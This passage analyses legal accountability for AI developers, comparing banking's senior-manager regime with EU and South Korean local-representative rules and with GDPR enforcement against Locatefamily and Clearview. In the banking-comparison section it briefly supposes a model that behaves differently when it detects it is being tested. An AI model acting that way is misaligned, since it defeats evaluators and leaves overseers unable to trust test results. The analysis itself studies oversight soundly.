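New York came closer with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes no executive personally liable. New York put the office that will oversee developers inside its Department of Financial Services, whose staff already supervise banks and insurers.

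In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". These arrangements create the kind of shared responsibility that Britain's banking commission objected to, although a committee can ask awkward questions and an auditor may find what executives have missed. The companies could easily improve the accord by naming the executive who must act on the auditor's findings.

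### How well does the comparison with banking hold?

A bank needs a licence, which British regulators can restrict or take away, but nobody in Britain needs one to develop a powerful AI model. This matters because a regulator that approves senior managers in advance must be able to stop a company from operating without them. Without a licensing requirement, the government could still fine a company that named nobody, but a rich developer might treat the fine as a business expense.

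Banks also have supervisors who visit them, read their internal papers and know their executives. Britain's AI Security Institute has experts who test advanced models, but it relies on developers to cooperate and cannot punish them. If a company overstated a model's safety, the institute could not demand internal emails that contradicted the claim.

Financial regulators can also tell who is responsible for what in a firm. They know what a chief finance officer does, because every large bank has one. Safety jobs at AI companies have different names and powers. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, created a "responsible scaling officer". A company that invents such a post can also redefine or abolish it, and the safety officer may not be the person who decides whether to release a model.

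Finance's long experience of failure is the hardest of these advantages to copy. When the PRA judged Abarca, it could compare him with other executives who had moved banks to new computer systems. It is much less clear what a competent head of research should do if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If experts disagree about which tests would have caught the problem, a fine for not taking reasonable steps would punish her for taking one side in a scientific dispute.

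AI developers also affect people through other companies, whereas a bank's customers deal with the bank itself. Thousands of businesses may build products on one model, and its developer cannot see everything they do with it. According to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, the Mills Review concluded that financial regulators can no longer supervise firms one at a time, because many firms depend on the same AI. A senior manager at the developer could fairly answer for the model's known faults and for warning customers about them, but not for a bank that ignored the warning.

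The FCA regulates around 50,000 firms, and Geale admitted that he could never be confident that all of them understood the risks. Supervising AI would be easier in this respect, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models and a small team of inspectors could get to know them all. But most of these companies are based outside Britain, and a British fine on an executive in San Francisco would be hard to collect.

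### What the regime could build

Supporters of a regime for AI developers can fairly reply that finance did not start with all these advantages either. The senior-manager regime itself created the statements of responsibilities that show which executive is in charge of what. A law could make AI companies define their important jobs in the same way within months, without waiting for agreement on how to make models safe.

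Regulators would also gain experience if the named executives had to report failures and near misses and explain what they had tried. After 30 such reports, a regulator could say with some authority that competent developers run a certain test before release. An executive who then skipped that test would struggle to defend her decision as reasonable.

For a senior-manager regime to work for AI, Parliament would also have to create licensing and inspection powers and pay for the staff to use them. Without these, the regime would do little more than list who holds which post.

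Britain could start with three named executives at each large developer: one responsible for the decision to release a model, one for protecting it from theft and one for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. At first, they should risk personal penalties only for misleading the regulator or defying a specific order, as under the Online Safety Act, because everybody already understands honesty and an executive who receives a specific order knows exactly what to do.

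The next step could be to make each executive answer for carrying out the safety framework her company has published. That would give regulators something to check, but it would also tempt companies to promise very little, so an outside body would have to set a minimum. Fines for failing to take reasonable steps should come last, once there are enough cases to show what those steps are. Some executives would escape punishment for bad decisions in the meantime, which is a serious drawback if a failure is severe. The regulator could limit this by issuing specific orders before a dangerous model is released, instead of waiting to argue after the harm about whether an executive acted reasonably.

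## What must a foreign AI provider's local representative do?

A foreign AI provider's local representative must keep documents about the provider's AI, supply information to the authorities and deal with them on the provider's behalf. The EU and South Korea require certain foreign companies to appoint one. The representative does not have to run or repair the AI, and neither law gives it the power to switch the AI off.

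Suppose the haulage company's hiring software comes from a firm in Texas with no office in Europe. If the software marks down women, a European regulator can write to the firm, but it can't enter the firm's offices and might never collect a fine. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, has the same difficulty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, allows the office's inspectors to enter only business premises in the EU.

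A local representative gives the regulator someone it can contact in its own jurisdiction. Friedl notes in a summary for the law firm Taylor Wessing that the EU already uses such representatives in its laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

### The EU's two kinds of representative

The AI Act has one article for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 22*, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the second, Article 54. Both require a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU, by written mandate, before it puts the system or model on the EU market. The mandate must cover these tasks:

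| Task | High-risk system (Article 22) | General-purpose model (Article 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The provider has written the technical documentation, declared that the system complies and had it properly assessed | The provider has written the technical documentation and met all its obligations for the model |
| Keep for 10 years | The documentation, the declaration, any certificate and the provider's contact details | The documentation and the provider's contact details |
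| Supply on request | Whatever is necessary to show that the system complies, including logs the provider controls | Whatever is necessary to show that the provider complies |
| Cooperate | In any action the authorities take on the system | In any action they take on the model, including when another company has built it into a product |
| Register | Enter the system in the EU database where required, or check the representative's details if the provider does it | No such task |

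The authorities may contact the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". The provider must enable the representative to do its work, so the Texan firm could not appoint a consultancy in Dublin and then refuse to send it any documents.

Verification is the hardest task, particularly for a model provider's representative. The Article 22 representative must confirm that certain documents exist and that the provider followed an appropriate procedure. The Article 54 representative must confirm that the provider has met all its obligations, which for the most capable models include evaluating the model and testing how it responds to attacks. Friedl notes that this may require access to many internal documents. A small consultancy could easily check that a test report exists but would struggle to judge whether the tests were good.

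If a provider does not appoint a representative and does not correct this, the authorities can restrict or ban its system or model. The provider also risks a fine. A company that imports a high-risk system into the EU must check that the provider has a representative. This check is a useful safeguard for a physical product such as a medical device, but it may be less useful for software that customers reach over the internet, because there may be no importer.

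### When the representative has to resign

The representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking its obligations under the Act. It must then immediately tell the authorities that it has resigned and why. Representatives for models inform the AI Office, and those for high-risk systems inform the national regulator.

Because of the words "has reason to consider", a representative cannot protect itself by leaving the documents unread. Claiming ignorance, as senior bankers once did to escape blame, would be a poor defence for a representative.

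Suppose the Dublin consultancy discovers that the Texan firm never tested its hiring software for bias against women, although its documentation claims that it did. If the consultancy resigns and reports this, the regulator learns of a problem it might otherwise have missed, but loses its European contact for the firm just as it starts to investigate. Neither article sets a notice period or requires the consultancy to stay until the firm finds a replacement. It is also unclear who keeps the documents afterwards, because the mandate that assigned this task has ended.

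A better rule would make the representative report first, give the regulator a copy of the file and keep answering questions until a successor takes over. The representative could refuse to do any other work for the provider in the meantime.

The representative also has a financial reason not to examine the provider too closely, since the provider is its client. Neither article requires the representative to be independent. A provider could apparently appoint its own European subsidiary, which could get documents more easily but would find it much harder to report its parent company. An outside firm can resign more freely, but it may see only what the provider chooses to send.

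### Starting dates and open-source models

Article 54 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 22 applies later, with the other high-risk duties.

Some providers of open-source models do not need a representative. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must release its model under a free licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and information about its architecture and use. The exemption is reasonable for a university group that gives a small model away, since much of what a regulator would want to see is already public.

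The exemption does not cover models that present systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. That limit is sensible because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Article 22 has no open-source exemption, so an open-source hiring tool from outside the EU would still need a representative.

### Which representatives risk a fine?

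Regulators will be able to fine a representative for a high-risk system, but apparently not one for a general-purpose model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* lists authorised representatives among the parties that can be fined for breaching their obligations for AI systems, with the same maximum as for providers and deployers. A Dublin consultancy with a turnover of 2 million euros would, as a small company, risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or 60,000 euros.

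Friedl writes that representatives may face fines, without distinguishing between the two kinds of representative. But the European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, names only providers. A national regulator might argue that it could fine model providers' representatives under the Act's general rule on penalties, which covers infringements by any "operator", a term that includes representatives. That argument looks weak, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models.

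The representative for a model therefore faces less risk of a penalty, even though it has more to verify. Fining it for a dangerous model it could not change would be unfair, but it could fairly be held responsible for its own failures, such as losing the documentation or lying to the AI Office. EU lawmakers could add those two failures to Article 101 without making the representative liable for anything the provider did.

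### The Commission's powers over model providers

For general-purpose models, the Commission's main powers apply directly to the provider, wherever it is. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

- broke the Act's rules on models;
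- ignored a request for documents or information, or gave a misleading answer;
- failed to take a measure the Commission had requested;
- refused to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which should make it harder for the provider to prepare for the tests.

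In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years to impose the fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

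The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, lets companies that build products on another company's model report breaches of the rules on models, including Article 54. A German start-up could complain that its American supplier had no representative, but Article 54 does not require the supplier to publish the representative's name, so the start-up might have to ask whether there is one.

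These powers make the representative less important. The Commission normally exchanges documents with the provider electronically and can evaluate many models over the internet, so it does not need a local address for either. The Commission still cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no money in Europe, but the representative does not solve that problem, because Article 54 does not make it pay the provider's fines. The threat of losing European customers probably gives the provider a stronger reason to cooperate than the representative does.

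### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 36 requires some foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, by an American government agency, a company may need one if it meets any of these thresholds:

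- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

A smaller company may also need a representative if the science ministry has fined it for defying an order to suspend a service or correct a breach. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* explains that the tests for total revenue and number of users resemble those in Korea's data protection law, and that the AI Act added the test for AI revenue. The added test greatly widens the rule, because a company with $7 million in AI revenue is fairly small.

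*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, called on the government to drop the revenue and user thresholds and base stricter oversight on whether a system is "high-impact". This Korean category covers AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

ITIF is right that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is. A small foreign company whose software reads hospital scans could fall below every threshold. But ITIF's proposal would exempt the provider of a chatbot with five million Korean users, unless the chatbot counted as high-impact. A better rule would require any foreign company that meets a threshold or offers high-impact AI to appoint a representative.

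#### Tasks and penalties

The company must appoint the representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry, according to Chambers. The English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the role as liaising with the government on the company's behalf.

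Article 36 gives the representative three jobs. It submits the company's reports on the safety of its largest models, and it files any request for the ministry to confirm whether the company's AI is high-impact. It also supports the safety measures required for high-impact AI, including by checking that the company's records are accurate and up to date. Guidance on the role has been available since the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

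Cooley, an American law firm, says the representative is legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports. But if the representative breaks the Act while doing its three jobs, Article 36 treats the breach as the company's own. This is a good rule because it stops a company from hiring the cheapest agent it can find and blaming the agent for a missing report. The EU's two articles contain nothing similar, though a provider covered by them must still meet its own obligations when its representative fails.

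A company that does not appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000 by Cooley's conversion. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least a thousand times as high. For a large company, the Korean fine might well cost less than paying a representative for several years.

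Even that fine is mostly theoretical for now, because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026. The International Trade Administration reports an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The grace period makes sense for difficult duties such as assessing risks, but a company that knows its revenue does not need a year to appoint a representative.

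### A contact with little control

The same four questions that applied to shipping's designated person show how limited both roles are.

| Question | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | A person or company established in the EU | A person or company established in the EU | A representative with a Korean address or office |
| For what? | Checking and keeping documents, supplying information, cooperating | Much the same, plus checking that the provider meets all its obligations | Submitting reports, making applications, checking records |
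| With what power over the AI? | None, but it must resign and report a breach | None, but it must resign and report a breach | None |
| At what risk? | A fine for its own failures | Apparently no fine under the Act | Apparently none, because the company answers for its breaches |

In both places the representative mainly acts as a point of contact and keeps documents. If the Texan firm's software marks down women, the consultancy in Dublin can send the regulator the technical file, but it can't correct the rankings. The haulage company's recruitment manager has more control over the outcome, because she can at least move a woman onto the shortlist.

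A point of contact is still useful when the provider is small and the regulator does not know it. The regulator gets a file in Europe and a person who has to reply, and it does not have to work out who is in charge at a firm abroad. The role is much less useful in an emergency, when the regulator needs somebody who can suspend the software that day.

Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by requiring the provider to name a head-office executive with the authority to suspend the AI, and to give the representative direct access to that executive at any hour. Naming the executive would avoid the vagueness that weakens the designated person's access to top management in shipping.

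## Have local representatives made foreign companies answerable?

Local representatives have made it easier to contact foreign companies that are willing to cooperate, but little evidence suggests that they have made unwilling ones answerable. The longest record comes from data protection law. Article 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many non-EU companies that handle personal data covered by the law to appoint a representative in the EU. Bird & Bird's *Fin(d)ing Dutch DPA imposes €525,000 fine for not having a GDPR representative* explains that authorities and individuals can then deal with the representative instead of the company.

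### A fine for having nobody in Europe

Locatefamily.com, a free website for finding lost relatives and old neighbours, publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, often without their knowledge. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), people found it hard to get their details deleted because the company had no representative in the EU. The authority fined the company for this and ordered it to appoint a representative.

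The Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000, and every two weeks of delay in appointing a representative would cost the company another €20,000, up to a maximum of €120,000. Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Dutch DPA imposes fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com* (2021) noted that there was no evidence of a representative the day after the authority announced the fine.

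It is unclear whether Locatefamily.com ever paid. The authority had set a deadline of 18 March 2021, so the extra penalty would have reached its maximum around mid-June. After that, the company could ignore the order at no further cost. A higher maximum might not have helped, because a company with nobody in Europe may have no money there for a regulator to seize.

### Can a victim sue the representative?

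World Compliance, an American company, published a database that included Baldo Sansó Rondón's personal data. It had appointed LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK as its representative, and Sansó Rondón asked the High Court in England to make the representative compensate him for World Compliance's alleged breaches of the GDPR.

Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021) reports that the court struck out Rondón's claim on 28 May 2021. He had relied on Recital 80, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, which says that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" when the company does not comply. The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, replied that Article 27 does not make the representative a defendant in the company's place. According to the law firm Wiggin, she reasoned that lawmakers who wanted such a system would have said so clearly in the binding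 text. 5 Essex Chambers points out that Recital 80 also says appointing a representative does not change the company's own liability.

She also saw a practical problem. A representative that took the company's place would need to be able to provide the remedy, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. LexisNexis could pass on a request to correct the database, but its role as representative gave it no control over what World Compliance published.

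The judge thought a representative did more than receive mail. EDPO's *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative* quotes her description of the role as "active rather than passive", focused on helping individuals and cooperating with regulators.

The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, and JD Supra reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in early 2022. But the High Court's reasoning is sensible. If representatives had to pay for everything their clients did, they would charge much more and turn away the riskiest companies, which regulators most need to reach.

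### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs from the internet, turns each one into a biometric code and offers facial recognition to law enforcement agencies. Its database holds more than 30 billion photographs, according to the law firm Hunton. In September 2024 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 30.5 million euros and ordered the company to stop its violations or pay up to 5.1 million more.

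Privacy authorities in Britain, France and Italy had already fined Clearview. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the Dutch authority said earlier European fines totaled more than $50 million and that it had seen no change in the company's practices. France imposed a further penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not paid its original fine of 20 million euros.

Clearview had not paid the Dutch fine by mid-2025, according to a later update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024). It is unclear whether any of the other authorities have collected anything.

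After the French fine, Clearview said that it had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). It called the Dutch decision to fine it €30.5 million unlawful and unenforceable. But it never lodged an objection, so it lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Its failure to object suggests that it did not expect to pay.

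A representative in Amsterdam would have made little difference. The authorities knew who ran the database and had told the company to stop, but could not make it pay. Under the reasoning in Rondón's case, they could not have collected the money from the representative either.

### Why South Korea wanted subsidiaries

South Korea's data protection law also requires large foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative to handle Korean users' complaints and help put right any harm. Many companies appointed an outside firm even though they had their own subsidiary in the country. In September 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission told 16 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to appoint their subsidiary instead.

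An amended law took effect the following month. It requires a foreign company that has set up a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its local representative, and requires the company's headquarters to supervise the representative, according to The Asia Business Daily. The rule also covers other Korean companies that the foreign company controls. MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy decree tightens oversight of foreign service providers* (2025) explains that control means owning at least 30% of the shares or having power over board appointments.

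The change makes sense because a law firm can forward a complaint about a chatbot but has no engineers who can delete the user's data. A subsidiary's staff can at least call their colleagues at headquarters. The subsidiary also has more to lose than a law firm if the company behaves badly, because it has a business in Korea to protect and the law firm would lose only a client.

OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline for switching. An official confirmed that the company had appointed a representative under the new rules.

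The subsidiaries have not solved every problem. On 9 September 2026 the commission told five companies to improve how they handled requests about personal data, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). It found that OpenAI's and Nike's representatives had dealt with complaints poorly. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, and Tesla Korea had answered in English. Wrtn, a Korean AI company, had not answered at all.

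Some of OpenAI's poor handling may date from before it changed its representative, because the commission was following up on an assessment from 2025. The cases of Wrtn and Tesla Korea are clearer, because both had a company in the country and their users still did not get a proper answer. Regulators therefore need to send test requests, much as an employer can test whether its overseer catches an AI system's errors.

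### One filing under the AI Basic Act

South Korea has had less success with the AI Basic Act. By May 2026 only Anthropic had reported a representative to the science ministry, according to DigitalToday reporter Son. Anthropic named its Korean subsidiary and designated a legal executive at its headquarters. That is better than naming only a local office, because the executive is closer to the people who run the AI, though a lawyer may not be able to suspend a model.

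Little had changed by August. 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, reports that Google had filed but still had to correct its application, and that OpenAI had not finished filing. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies by the end of the year to hear why they were late. Apparently no newer count had been published by early December.

A ministry official told Son that companies were still working out details such as how much authority a representative should have. The official said the companies were more worried about possible effects on their contracts and under international law than about the penalty for a simple violation.

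This is plausible because Korean law treats a representative's breach of the Act as the company's own, which gives OpenAI good reason to decide first what its representative may promise or sign. The penalty for failing to appoint a representative is also small, a flat 20 million won (about $14,000) under the Act's decree, according to the lawyer 이's 2026 column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. She considers this strict because a first offence costs as much as a third, but it also means that the fine does not rise for repeat offences. The ministry is not yet collecting fines.

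Another reason for the delay, people in the industry told the reporter, is that the companies were already talking to the ministry, so a formal appointment did not seem urgent. Some companies may also be waiting for a new law. The Act currently lets a company choose a law firm as its representative, but a bill from May 2026 would give priority to the company's own subsidiary and require a named person whom the ministry can always reach.

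OpenAI's different responses to the two laws suggest that a firm deadline helps. It met the data protection deadline a day early, but had not completed its filing under the AI Basic Act more than six months after that Act took effect. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI already had a data protection representative and only had to replace it. Still, the ministry could learn more by setting a date for the fines to start and publishing a short explanation of what authority a representative needs.

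#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's representatives have had little time to build a record, because the duty to appoint them for high-risk systems has not started yet. Outsiders would also find it hard to count appointments for general-purpose models, since providers need not publish their representatives' names. Korea requires companies to put the representative's name, address, phone number and email address online. The EU could copy this rule at almost no cost.

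### The companies the rules miss

Compliance can be high even when the threshold for appointing a representative is badly chosen. Under South Korea's games law, all 81 foreign companies that had to appoint a representative in 2026 did so. But only 40 of the 277 foreign games companies that the regulator had asked to correct problems over the previous three years were among those 81, according to *해외 게임사 국내대리인 제도 '구멍'…시정 요청 업체 86%는 대상 밖* (곽, 2026). Of 18 foreign companies that received formal corrective orders, 16 had no representative.

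The rule did not apply to most of these companies, so they had not broken it. One of the law's thresholds is 1,000 installations a day in Korea for a single game, so a company with 20 small games can stay below it. One French company received 22 requests about 19 games. Kim Jae-won, the member of parliament who obtained the figures, wants the rule to cover companies that repeatedly need correcting, whatever their size.

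The same problem could arise with AI, because the AI Basic Act also relies mainly on the size thresholds that ITIF criticised. It would be better to require a smaller company to appoint a representative after a second serious complaint than to wait until the ministry has fined it.

A new rule in Korean e-commerce law comes closer to this. From 21 January 2027, large overseas sellers and platforms will need a representative. Smaller ones will also need one if they break the law, cause or threaten serious harm to consumers, and receive an order to hand over information. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that Korea's Fair Trade Commission will immediately investigate companies that fail to comply. A three-month grace period does not postpone the duty to appoint a representative.

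### What might move an unwilling company

A regulator that can't enforce a penalty against a foreign company can sometimes act against its customers. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview's service was illegal and that they could expect hefty fines. A Dutch business would probably take the warning seriously, since the authority can inspect it and collect the fines. But Clearview maintained that it served only agencies outside the EU, so losing Dutch customers would cost it very little.

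The same threat should work much better on OpenAI, which wants to do business in South Korea and has an agreement with the science ministry on using AI in the public sector. The ministry could refuse to buy AI from any company that had not named its representative. This would require no new international agreement, and it would give the company a commercial reason to decide quickly what authority its representative has.

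A regulator could put pressure on a consumer service such as DeepSeek's chatbot through app stores, because Apple and Google have too much business in Europe and Korea to ignore a lawful order to remove an app. Some users would switch to the website or run DeepSeek's published models themselves, but many would choose another chatbot. Payment companies could similarly hurt a subscription service by refusing to process its payments. They would have much less effect on Locatefamily.com, which is free, so a regulator would do better to ask search engines to leave out its pages.

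These measures also hurt users who have done nothing wrong, and a government could misuse them to silence a service it dislikes. Before using them, a regulator should therefore need a finding that the company broke the law, and the company should have a fair chance to contest it. A missing representative alone would rarely justify blocking a service, but it might if people were coming to harm and had no other way to get a response.

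Directors are a more promising target when a company has no customers or money in the country. In 2024 Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch authority, said the authority would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's management personally. According to NL Times, he said directors are already liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR and have the power to stop it, but do nothing. This is a much fairer basis for liability than the one Rondón proposed, because it depends on what directors knew and could control.

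A director who lives in the United States could also refuse to pay, but she might find it harder than her company does to avoid Europe for the rest of her career. The authority would first have to prove what she knew. An unwilling company is unlikely to help, but its public statements might provide evidence. Clearview's chief, Hoan Ton-That, responded publicly to the French fine in 2022, so he could hardly claim he had never heard of it, though he could still say he believed the law did not apply.
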